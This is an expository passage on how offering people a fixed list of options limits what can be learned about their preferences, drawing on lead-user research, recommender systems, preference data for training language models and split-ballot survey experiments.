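Another approach is to let users propose the product. *Lead users* are people who have a need before most of the market does, and who often build their own solutions. In the late 1990s, 3M began sending teams to find such people, sometimes in unrelated fields. One team working on surgical infections consulted vets and theatrical make-up artists.

A 2002 study by Gary Lilien and colleagues compared work with lead users to 3M's usual methods. In five divisions, they found five funded ideas from work with lead users and 42 from conventional market research and in-house development. The lead-user ideas had average forecast sales of $146 million a year after five years, compared with $18 million for the others.

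These figures are the company's forecasts, not actual sales. Staff who had put effort into a new method might have been optimistic about its products, and sales of original ideas are harder to forecast than sales of small improvements. The comparison also included only five lead-user ideas, and 3M didn't assign teams to the two methods at random, so the more ambitious teams may have chosen the new one. An eightfold difference is large enough to suggest that the method helped, but how much it helped is unclear.

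*User-generated versus designer-generated products* (Nishikawa, Schreier and Ogawa, 2013) uses sales data from the Japanese retailer Muji to compare products based on customers' ideas with those of the company's designers. Fuchs (2017), in *How best to market a crowdsourced product?*, reports that over three years the customers' products earned about five times as much revenue on average, with gross margins six times as large. They were also much more likely to survive the three-year trial period. Advertising a product as a customer's idea can itself raise sales, but by at most 20% in field experiments, far too little to explain a fivefold gap.

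Muji still decided which ideas to make, so better selection could explain part of the gap. Its contributors were ordinary customers, who may not have been lead users. But the sales answer the main objection to the 3M study, at least for household goods. When users can add to the list of possible products, some of their additions sell much better than professionals' ideas.

### Clicks on items that software chose

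A supermarket shopper can walk past everything on the shelves, but a *recommender system*, the software that picks posts or videos for each person, shows only a tiny fraction of what is available. If a user hasn't clicked on a video, it may be because they disliked it or because the software didn't show it to them.

The software then uses those clicks to decide what to show next. Suppose someone would click on one in five chess videos and one in ten cooking videos. An app shows ten chess videos and the person clicks on none, which happens about 11% of the time. The app switches to cooking, gets some clicks, and shows more cooking. Because it no longer shows chess videos, it can't collect the clicks that would correct its mistake, and the added cooking clicks make the switch look increasingly justified.

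The remedy is to pick some items at random. If the app chose 50 of the next 1,000 videos by tossing a coin between chess and cooking, the person would see about 25 chess videos and click on about five. That is twice the rate for cooking, so the app could start to correct its recommendations. Random picks sometimes show users things they don't want, so companies keep the random share small.

Random choice also lets researchers correct records in which some people were more likely than others to see an item. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 100 play chess. It shows a chess video to a random 80% of the players, and half of those click. It also shows the video to a random 10% of the other 900, and a tenth of those click. That makes 49 clicks from 170 viewers, or 29%. To estimate the click rate if everyone saw the video, the researchers divide each group's clicks by that group's chance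 of seeing it. The 40 clicks from players become 50, and the nine from everyone else become 90. The total is 140 clicks from 1,000 people, or 14%.

This works only if everyone had some chance of seeing the video. If the app never showed it to people who don't play chess, there are no clicks from them to scale up. A video that nobody has made can't appear in anyone's feed, so randomisation can't reveal demand for it either.

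### Feeds that people steer in writing

Since 2025, several teams have tested feeds that respond to written requests as well as clicks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, combine the two in one score:

score = predicted engagement + w × match with the request

Here w sets how much the request counts. A language model judges how well a sample of items fits various requests, and a smaller, faster model learns to imitate those judgments. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, the system increased their sense of control and their satisfaction with the recommendations without reducing engagement. The matching is not always precise. For example, a request for "movies with a green ogre" returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

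Written requests can contain information that click-based predictions miss. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined how Meta's usual ranking software predicted people's likelihood of pressing "Show less" on different posts. The 90th percentile of this prediction was 0.208 for posts that matched the preferences people had expressed and 0.199 for posts that didn't. The software hardly distinguished between the two groups, and the small difference was in the wrong direction.

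A new request is both valuable and hard to use because there may be no clicks to go with it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that shows people their inferred interests and lets them add or remove some. If someone who has never watched a painting video adds "painting", the system searches for videos on the topic, boosts them in the ranking and can reserve a few top places for them. The researchers switched off each of these parts in turn for randomly chosen users and measured the share of new interests for which people got at least one matching video the same day. That share fell by 13.7 percentage points without the search, 11.1 without the reserved places and 8.7 without the boost. These results show that the system acts on requests, but not that people were happier with their feeds.

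Xu and colleagues have better evidence on that, from an experiment that ran for several months on adult users in the US and Canada. The control group could give standard reasons for disliking a post, such as "spam". The treatment group also saw reasons that a language model had written for that particular post, and the feed adjusted to their answers. People in the treatment group chose the model's reasons 76% of the time. They disliked 2.7% fewer posts than the control group and dismissed 1.7% fewer. Showing the model's reasons without changing the ranking did not significantly reduce either figure.

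The full system also accepts typed and spoken requests, but the experiment tested only the buttons. It therefore shows the benefit of a better menu, written on the spot for each post, rather than the benefit of letting people ask for whatever they like. The improvements are small, perhaps partly because few people use such controls.

When people do write their own requests, they often leave out things that matter to them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. One participant asked for sports scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got mostly soccer. When an AI interviewer asked which sports, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

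Everyone in the study wrote a first description. Half then answered the interviewer's questions, while the other half wrote a second description with advice on what to include. Each person compared the two resulting feeds without being told which was which.

| Second feed based on | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
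| Second written description | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The advice alone made little difference, so people seem to have needed to be asked about their particular case. The interview may also have changed what they wanted. People who had been interviewed gave lower ratings than the other group did, even to the feed based on their first description. Popowski and colleagues suggest that thinking in detail about their preferences had made the interviewed people harder to please.

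More detail did not always help. Some participants found the interview feed repetitive, and one who had asked for *Star Wars* posts got several unrelated ones. The feeds drew on a fixed collection of 20,000 posts, and the interviewer asked what people wanted without checking what was available. If few posts met someone's main request, the ranking could fill up with posts that only had the right tone or style. Someone who just wanted something good to read might have done better with a vaguer request. But a detailed request is more useful for finding out what people want, because it records a wish even when none of the available posts could satisfy it.

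Small tests of another tool for Bluesky suggest that people use written requests alongside simpler controls. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people try three versions of a feed builder, each with more options than the last. Participants used broad controls to set a direction, reacted to individual posts to refine the results, and used filters to remove what they didn't want. Having more options didn't necessarily feel like more work. It mattered more whether people could see what their instructions had done and fix them when the feed got something wrong.

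## AI training data: choices among answers a model wrote

Companies train the language models behind chatbots partly on people's choices between answers. A *preference dataset* is a record of these choices. Training on one usually takes four steps:

1. Someone writes a prompt, such as "I'm struggling with a loss", and a language model generates two to four answers. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
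2. A person reads the answers and picks the best one.
3. Researchers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second program that gives any answer a score. They adjust it until the differences in score predict people's choices as well as possible, using the two-option choice formula.
4. They adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

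For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. One reason they give for still asking people is that programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding, but not whether a story is engaging. Seventeen language models wrote all the answers. In other projects, the model that researchers are training writes the answers.

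*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt about loss to show how comparisons can miss what people want. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose the model gives a religious answer 1% of the time and a secular one otherwise. If researchers sample two answers, they will get one of each only about 2% of the time. The other 98% of comparisons don't show which kind people prefer.

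The last step of training has a similar limit. Halpern and colleagues give its ideal result as

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

where k sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If religious answers score 2 points higher and k is 1, their odds go up by a factor of e², or 7.4, and their share rises from 1% to about 7%. An answer that the model never gave before stays at zero, however high it would score.

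The list also affects the scores of the answers on it. Halpern and colleagues show that, with enough comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank answers by how often people prefer them to a random answer from the list. Suppose there are three answers to the prompt about loss, and the third gives practical advice. People prefer the religious answer to the secular one 60% of the time, the religious to the practical 60%, and the secular to the practical 75%. The religious answer's average win rate against the other two is 60% and the secular answer's is 57.5%, so the religious answer ranks first. If the model happens to produce the practical answer in three slightly different wordings, the religious answer still averages 60%, but the secular one rises to 66% and ranks first, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

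### A survey with more varied answers

To find out how much the model's usual answers leave out, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used two dimensions that didn't depend on those answers. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found them in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions.

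The researchers chose these two dimensions using both the literature and a pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants could describe a better answer if they liked none of those offered, and everyone wrote their own ideal answers to four prompts. The researchers sorted these answers by the values they expressed, and the two dimensions stood out among the four they were considering. They acknowledge that the pilot could have missed other values that matter to people.

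The main survey covered 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose between four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Of the other three, one leaned one way, one leaned the other way, and one balanced the two. Llama also wrote these three when the researchers asked it for different perspectives, and the researchers picked and labelled them by hand. For about 70% of the prompts, these answers differed along one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

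The researchers scored each choice on two dimensions. A secular-rational or self-expressive choice got 1 point, a balanced one got half a point, and a traditional or survival-oriented one got 0. They then averaged each person's points on each dimension. In every country, people's averages were spread widely over both dimensions. The five countries looked much alike, perhaps because the prompts were about everyday matters rather than politics.

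The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge how each answer compared with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expressive side on average. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, they took the models' lowest score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. One unusually traditional and survival-oriented model could therefore have raised the figure a lot by lowering those minimums.

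The 41% is also not the share of people who are happy with what chatbots give them. The main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, and there were many:

| Country | Choices that went to the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Picking at random would have given 25%. The researchers had a good reason to leave these choices out, because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, and counting it would have given that side two of the four answers. But Americans chose the default more often than the other three answers combined. They may have liked it for reasons unrelated to values, such as its clarity. The survey is good evidence that people differ in ways the models' usual answers don't reflect, but weak evidence that most people dislike those answers.

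### Why sampling more answers didn't help

Model developers usually sample answers independently of one another. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one.

If each answer had about a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four would contain a traditional answer 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). At that rate, reaching 60% would take 23 answers, and people usually see at most four. Even 23 might not be enough, because the chance is probably close to zero for some prompts.

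Developers can also raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, but this didn't reliably produce more varied values. At a high temperature, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times with "Of course!" and some version of "What's on your mind?". Using several models didn't solve the problem either, because all 21 leaned the same way.

But the models can write traditional answers when asked, so the researchers had a single model write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction doesn't mention any particular values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented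 answer from 30% to 53%. For the prompt about procrastination, one of GPT-4o's answers now suggested trying five minutes of work, and another said that slowing down for a conversation is valuable in itself.

To test whether better lists lead to better training, the researchers used about 6,000 prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset with participants from 75 countries. They made three versions of the answer sets. In the first, one model wrote each answer independently; in the second, 21 models did; and in the third, one model wrote all the answers in a set together. A judge based on GPT-4o then picked the answer in each set that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on these picks. The table shows how often the smaller model's answers fitted the value better after training than before, so 50% means no change.

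| Value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

These results are for direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen answers more likely than rejected ones without using a reward model. The researchers tried four methods on both models. Answers written together gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, model and value. The exception was the smaller model when the researchers put examples of survival-oriented answers in its prompt instead of training it.

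No people took part in this experiment. The same judge picked the answers and scored the results, and it agreed with the researchers' labels 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. Relying on this judge is a bigger problem for the successes than for the failures. If a model can't learn the judge's preferences even when the same judge grades it, the list probably had too little variety. The successes show that the method helps with two dimensions the researchers picked in advance. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is the weaker half of their case, and that they would ideally have shown gains for many other kinds of preference.

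### The dataset and outside tests

The team then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first round of each conversation, people chose between three answers written together and one default answer. In later rounds, all four were written together. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

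Collecting the data was expensive, with pay ranging from $28 to $90 an hour. The team removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English. A language model drafted the shared prompts, and the researchers told it to avoid politics, health and several other sensitive subjects. Participants could still raise these subjects in their own prompts.

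In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared the answers in this dataset with those in PRISM. (Smitha Milli also co-led the Community Alignment study.) They trained a program to find recurring differences between paired answers without using people's choices. Paired answers in PRISM differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Those in Community Alignment differed more in content and values, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Both projects had asked people to talk about their values, so this contrast probably comes from how the researchers generated the answers.

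The choices can be hard to interpret. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, after allowing for length. People may not want environmental advice, or the model, when asked for diverse values, may have added it where it wasn't useful. The model determines how the answers differ, and they may not differ in the ways people care about.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging test in *PLURAL*. They trained a small Llama model on Community Alignment choices from one country and checked whether its answers moved closer to that country's scores in a separate study of cultural values. The answers improved moderately for India and not at all for Brazil. Training on their own dataset worked better, reducing the error by 16% to 28% across five countries. When people in India compared the two models, they picked the *PLURAL*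 one as more typical of their country's values 62% of the time. People in Brazil picked it 52% of the time, too close to half to show a clear preference.

The target in this test was a national average, which may be unfair to Community Alignment, because the survey behind Community Alignment found large differences within countries and small ones between them. The *PLURAL* data also depend on preset options. They started as answers to fixed-choice questions in an international values survey, so the survey's designers, rather than a chatbot, decided what people could say. Language models then turned each person's answers into invented prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply.

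Training can also lose variety that is in the data. Agarwal and colleagues found that their models for different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Models trained only on the preferred answers, without the rejected ones, kept 30%.

Researchers can also build the list from things people have written. *CommunityBench* (2026) uses Reddit comments, drops those that are too similar, and mixes popular with unpopular comments and positive with negative ones. This avoids relying on a model's idea of diversity, but it limits the options to what Reddit users posted.

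### Letting people reject every answer

"None of these" is a simple option to add to any list. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give this option a value of zero in the choice formula. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often people choose it to how often they choose "none of these".

Suppose two prompts each have two equally popular answers. For the first prompt, 45% of people choose each answer and 10% reject both. For the second, 5% choose each and 90% reject both. If people couldn't reject both answers, both prompts would show a 50–50 split. When they can, each answer to the first prompt scores ln(45/10), or 1.5, and each answer to the second scores ln(5/90), or −2.9. A score below zero means that people would typically rather have neither answer.

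Rho and Lee tested this on 1,000 film-review prompts, using a very small language model and simulated choices rather than real people. When the model wrote one answer per prompt, the reward model accepted 104 bad answers. When the model wrote 32 per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, the number rose to 210, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model overrates. Writing the answers in two batches of 16, with a stricter threshold after each, cut the number to 63 with little loss of average quality. The stricter threshold accounts for much of this improvement, but it requires a reward scale with a meaningful zero.

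Rejections are also direct evidence that people may want something unlisted, though they don't show what it is. Developers sometimes discard this evidence. Wang and colleagues let people answer "Neither response is valid", then removed every comparison that received even one such answer, along with comparisons on which people strongly disagreed. This makes the remaining data cleaner, but it hides the prompts for which the list was worst. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a project on images of public space, let people answer "neutral" on criteria that a community had defined. Its training method required one preferred image per pair, so the researchers had to reduce these judgments to a single choice.

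Being unable to decide is different from disliking every answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends a separate "unsure" option, because someone who has to give a rating may give one that reflects no real preference. Some evidence suggests that weak preferences are a problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. The researchers then used only the strong preferences for testing because these were more consistent.

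Developers who replace people with AI judges can't count on the judges to reject a list that has no good option. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems in which no option met the requirements. Three chose "none of the above" 56% to 61% of the time, and the fourth chose it 3% of the time. No model chose it when a correct option existed. The models included GPT-5.2, and newer ones may do better.

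### Reasons, edits and written feedback

People can also describe what was missing. PRISM asked participants for written comments at the end of a conversation, and one complained that the model hadn't asked any questions. Choices among the answers could not have revealed this complaint if none of the answers included a question.

In Community Alignment, 44% of comparisons come with a written reason. Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 of these reasons against the features their program had found in each pair of answers. About 60% matched at least one of the four features present, compared with 33% for four random features. The rest may have been too vague to match or mentioned something the program had missed. People also aren't always good at explaining their own choices, so even a clear reason may not be the real one.

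Reasons can help even when they only concern the listed options. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone who says they picked a mushroom for its colour and shape, which suggests something the choice alone wouldn't show, that weight doesn't matter to them. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between pairs and then see in plain language what the program has inferred about them. They can confirm or remove each inference, or in another version move it to a different category. This is an easy way to catch mistakes, but people can't use it to add a feature that the program hasn't already identified.

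Editing an answer, or writing one from scratch, gives people more freedom than choosing among a model's answers. Someone who adds a line about prayer to a secular answer shows what they wanted even if no model offered it. Editing is easier than writing, but the model's draft may influence the result, as a suggested donation influenced how much museum visitors would give. In the Community Alignment pilot, people wrote their own answers, which the researchers used to choose the value dimensions for the later survey rather than as training examples.

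Standard training uses only people's choices among answers, so developers need other methods to learn from what people write. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that learns from ordinary conversations, where a user might reply "that's too long" or ask for something different. Such replies are abundant, and nobody has to write a list of options to collect them. However, few public datasets of these conversations exist, and people who stop using a chatbot without complaining leave no feedback.

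*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) aims to reduce the cost of detailed feedback. It uses a small number of written critiques to improve a cheaper grader, which then scores the rest of the training. In one test, the researchers used about 300 project proposals to train Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety experiments. A stronger language model wrote the critiques in place of human experts, so the test can show whether a grader learns from written feedback but not whether it learns what people want.

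## Survey experiments: asking with a list and without one

In a *split-ballot* experiment, researchers divide a survey's respondents at random and give each half a different form of the same question. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold similar opinions, so a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the form of the question. With 500 people in each half, two percentages near 50% would seldom differ by more than 6 points by chance alone.

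Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser used this design in the 1970s to study what Americans want from a job. Half the respondents saw a card with five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The other half answered in their own words, and Salganik reports in *Wiki surveys* that nearly 60% of their answers fell outside the five on the card. Schuman and Presser then rewrote the list using what people had said. This brought the results of the two forms closer, but they still didn't match.

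Pollsters sometimes ask an open question in a pilot study and turn the most common answers into a list of options, a method described in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021). Such a list is less likely to miss what most people think, but it deliberately leaves out rarer answers.

After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters, "What one issue mattered most to you in deciding how you voted for president?" One group heard five issues in random order and could name one not on the list, while the other group heard no list.

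| Answer | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| Something other than the five issues | 8% | 43% |

People who heard the list were free to name other issues, but few did. The economy was the most common answer in both groups, and in each it made up about 60% of the answers that named one of the five listed issues. The list therefore seems to have drawn people away from other issues without favouring the economy over the other four. Either form of the question would identify the leading issue, but the two would give very different estimates of how many voters had something else in mind.

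A survey can miss even the most common answer if its list leaves that answer out. In 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published an experiment that used a deliberately bad list. They asked one group of Americans to name the country's most important problem, and offered another group four to choose from: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. Only about 2% of the first group named any of these. In the second group, 60% chose one of them, although the question invited people to name a different problem if they preferred.

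Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important national and world events or changes of the past half-century. About 1% of people named the invention of the computer unprompted, but about 30% picked it from a list. The list may have produced the better answer here, since people thinking of wars may not have realised that an invention counted. Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel (2020), in *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, review these early experiments and conclude that both formats gave reasonable and informative results, even where they differed. They also cite a 2003 online experiment about the most important problem facing the internet, in which the two formats produced much the same ranking of problems.

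### What comes to mind and what matters

People usually answer an open question with whatever they can think of in a few seconds. Critics therefore object that open questions measure *salience*, how readily something comes to mind, rather than how much it matters. A voter might care more about schools than petrol prices, but mention petrol because they filled up the car that morning. Earlier questions in the survey can also bring a topic to mind. Pew finds that people are much more likely to mention a topic in an open question if they have just answered multiple-choice questions about it, so it usually puts open questions near the beginning.

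Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested the objection with an experiment and found that, on balance, open answers reflect people's important concerns. This is good evidence that people mention things they care about, but they may leave out other things they care about just as much.

A question that pollsters have asked Americans since the 1930s shows how this can happen: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In autumn 2009, during an economic crisis, about half of respondents named the economy or unemployment, and about 1% named global warming or the environment. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, suspected that the wording was partly responsible. They randomly gave 906 members of a national panel one of four versions of the question, all without a list.

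| The question asked about the most important or serious problem facing… | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| the country today | 49% | 1% |
| the world today | 32% | 7% |
| the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| the world in the future, if nothing is done to stop it | 10% | 25% |

Another experiment, with 3,486 people, measured the effect of each change in wording. Asking about the world instead of the country reduced the share of economic answers by 17 percentage points, asking about the future instead of today by 14, and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" by 7. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no clear difference.

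The last version doesn't necessarily reveal people's true priorities, because someone can sincerely think that unemployment is the biggest problem in America now and that climate change will be the biggest problem in the world later. Yeager and colleagues don't consider the traditional question flawed, and recommend asking both. But their results show that an open question can exclude answers too. The words "this country today" discourage people from naming a future or global threat, much as leaving that threat off a list would. Asking for a single problem also restricts answers, because a problem that everyone considered the second most important would get no mentions.

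In a telephone survey of 1,005 adults, Yeager and colleagues also asked how much effort the government should put into serious future problems, and 76% answered "a great deal" or "a lot." This is only weak evidence of support for action on climate change, because the question didn't name a problem, and it is easy to approve of effort on unnamed problems.

### Deciding which form is right

Split-ballot experiments on opinions show only whether two forms of a question produce similar answers. They usually can't show which form is better, because researchers have no known standard to check opinions against, as Kalton and Schuman explain in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982).

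Pew's 23-point difference on the economy, for example, has several possible explanations. The list may have reminded people of an issue that had decided their vote. It may have offered them an easy answer that replaced a more personal one. Or some people without the list may have talked about taxes or their jobs, which they considered part of the economy but the people sorting the answers did not. Each of these explanations would produce the same percentages.

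Researchers can look for indirect evidence by checking whether answers fit with other things they know about the same people. Silber and colleagues did this with Germans who didn't vote in the 2013 federal election, to find out whether their explanations were their real reasons or justifications made up afterwards. Interviewers asked one sample before the election why they would probably not vote, and a different sample after it why they had not voted.

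Complaints that parties and politicians were selfish made up 30% of the reasons before the election and 10% afterwards. Circumstances such as illness or lack of time rose from 10% to 26%. Part of this change is unsurprising, since few people can predict in August that they will be ill in September. The researchers then compared the reasons with people's answers to multiple-choice questions. For example, they checked whether people who blamed selfish parties also agreed that parties only care about votes. The reasons and the multiple-choice answers were related, more strongly after the election than before.

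This suggests that open answers contain real reasons, but that people explain what they have done better than what they expect to do. That makes open answers less useful for finding out about unlisted options, because people have to imagine choosing something they have never been offered. The evidence also covers only people who admit to not voting. About 15% of the sample after the election said they hadn't voted, but the true figure for the country was 28.5%.

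### Skipped questions

On average, 1% to 2% of people on Pew Research Center's online panel skip a closed question, while about 18% skip an open one. To find out why, Pew compared 92 open questions asked between 2018 and 2021.

The question that people skipped least asked Democrats whom they wanted as their party's candidate for president in 2020. The one they skipped most asked whether there were "any other measures", beyond those listed, that would do a lot to reduce inequality between Black and White Americans. More than half of people left it blank, though some may have done so because they had nothing to add. Pew suggests that most people had to think hard about the issue, perhaps for the first time.

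The effort a question required was the best predictor of whether people skipped it. The typical skip rate was twice as high for moderately demanding questions as for easy ones, and three times as high for the most demanding. People on phones skipped more than people on computers, and about 60% of the panel used a phone or tablet. Political questions had higher skip rates only on mobile devices.

People seem more willing to answer an interviewer than to type an answer. Fewer than 8% of the German non-voters gave no reason when an interviewer asked for one in person. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that almost everyone in American election surveys answered open questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to express themselves. If so, skipped questions make the answers less representative of people with weak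 opinions, but not of people who struggle with words. The pattern may differ in other surveys. *Open ended survey questions* found that some groups of former students were more likely to respond than others, possibly because they had more time, had something to complain about, or didn't fit the listed categories.

### Sorting the answers

Researchers have to sort open answers into categories before they can count them. The German election study used 38 categories for people's reasons for not voting, and Silber and colleagues combined these into five. One of the five included both "Politicians are incompetent" and "My vote has no influence". Although the respondents never saw a list, the published results are percentages for categories that researchers wrote.

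The choice of categories can determine which answer comes first. In the telephone survey by Yeager and colleagues, 21% of people who got the new question named global warming or the environment, and 16% named the economy or unemployment. The researchers counted the cost of living and government debt separately, at 3% each. Including these under the economy, which is not obviously wrong either, would have put it first, by 22% to 21%.

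The cost of sorting answers is a major reason pollsters came to prefer closed questions, but language models can now do much of the sorting. In *Do AIs Know What the Most Important Issue Is?*, Jonathan Mellon and colleagues (2024) had several models sort answers from the British Election Study into 50 categories. The best model matched the original human coding 93.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for a second person. When they tested only new answers that differed from those already in the records, the model was 81% accurate and the person was 89% accurate.

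Leah von der Heyde and colleagues (2025) got worse results with German answers about why people take part in surveys. Accuracy varied widely between models, and only one they had trained specially for the task was good enough. The other models misclassified some reasons more often than others, which changed how common each reason appeared. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks. But these tests measure agreement with human coders who use a fixed set of categories, so a perfect score would still leave the problem of who chose the categories. Keeping the original answers at least lets other researchers sort them differently.

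### Aims that people forget

People leave things out when a pollster asks for a single answer, and also when they have plenty of space and a personal reason to be thorough. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then ticked every aim that was relevant to them on a longer list the researchers had prepared, and marked which of the ticked aims matched something they had already written.

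In Study 1, 62 MBA students imagined choosing a business school again. They wrote down 7.4 aims on average, then recognised 7.6 more on a list of 28. When they ranked the aims, 71% had left at least one of their own top five out of their written lists, and 10% had left out the most important one.

Study 2 repeated this with 70 executive MBA students, who ranked their aims a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The 28 students in Study 3 were choosing a summer internship and had a week to think about their aims, with a reminder halfway through.

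| Study | Ticked aims they had written down | Ticked aims they had missed | People who missed one of their top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Business school | 6.0 | 7.6 | 71% |
| 2. Business school, ranked a week later | 6.6 | 7.7 | 79% |
| 3. Internship, after a week's thought | 6.8 | 7.9 | – |

The students in Study 3 rated each aim from 1 to 9 instead of ranking them. The aims they had written down averaged 7.4, and the ones they had missed averaged 6.8. Bond and colleagues emphasise that this difference is small.

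The rankings suggest a somewhat larger one. In Study 1, 56% of the aims that students ticked were ones they had missed. If importance had no effect on memory, about 2.8 of the average student's top five aims would have been missed ones, but the actual figure was 1.4. People therefore tend to remember what matters most to them, which fits Geer's experiment, but not reliably enough for a researcher to treat an omission as a sign of indifference.

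People forget some of their aims without a list, but the researchers' list was incomplete too. Students in Study 1 wrote down an average of 1.8 aims that were not among the 28 listed. The researchers added three of the popular ones for Study 2, including a school's ranking, an obvious consideration for someone choosing a business school.

Bond and colleagues found something similar at a real company. In 1995, Keeney helped the disk-drive maker Seagate define the aims of its new software business. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about particular groups such as customers and shareholders, and sent each person a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 aims. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half. Nine of the 12 mentioned sustaining growth, for example, but only one mentioned being a good corporate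 citizen.

When the executives saw the full list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the student studies, because the executives approved the list as a group rather than ticking each aim privately. An executive who didn't care about corporate citizenship had little reason to object to it in front of colleagues. But people still left out a lot, even though the interviews gave them much more help than a typical survey does.

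### Prompts that help people remember

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked 78 students why they had left out so many of their aims in choosing a poster. About half said they had focused too narrowly, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

The researchers then reanalysed their earlier studies for signs of narrow thinking. They sorted the aims into four categories and found that students remembered many more from some categories than from others. Their method weakens this evidence because they ranked each student's categories by how many aims the student had remembered, so the top category would look better than average even if students remembered aims at random.

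Their experiments with prompts are more informative. In the largest one, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 aims for an internship. The researchers then gave each student one of six requests for more, chosen at random. All but the first request began with a statement that people usually list fewer than half of their important aims at first, and that most can add more with a little extra thought.

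| Request | Average number of aims added | People who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list (no explanation) | 0.6 | 20% |
| Add any more | 2.8 | 88% |
| Add at least three | 3.1 | 87% |
| Add at least six | 3.9 | 94% |
| Add at least nine | 4.9 | 87% |
| Add any more, under four headings | 3.6 | 81% |

Simply asking people to check their lists had almost no effect. Telling them they had probably missed something made a large difference, and setting a high target helped further, even though most people didn't reach it. On average, students rated the added aims about as highly as their original ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9), which suggests they weren't just padding their lists to meet the target. A human or AI interviewer could press for more in the same way without suggesting any particular answer.

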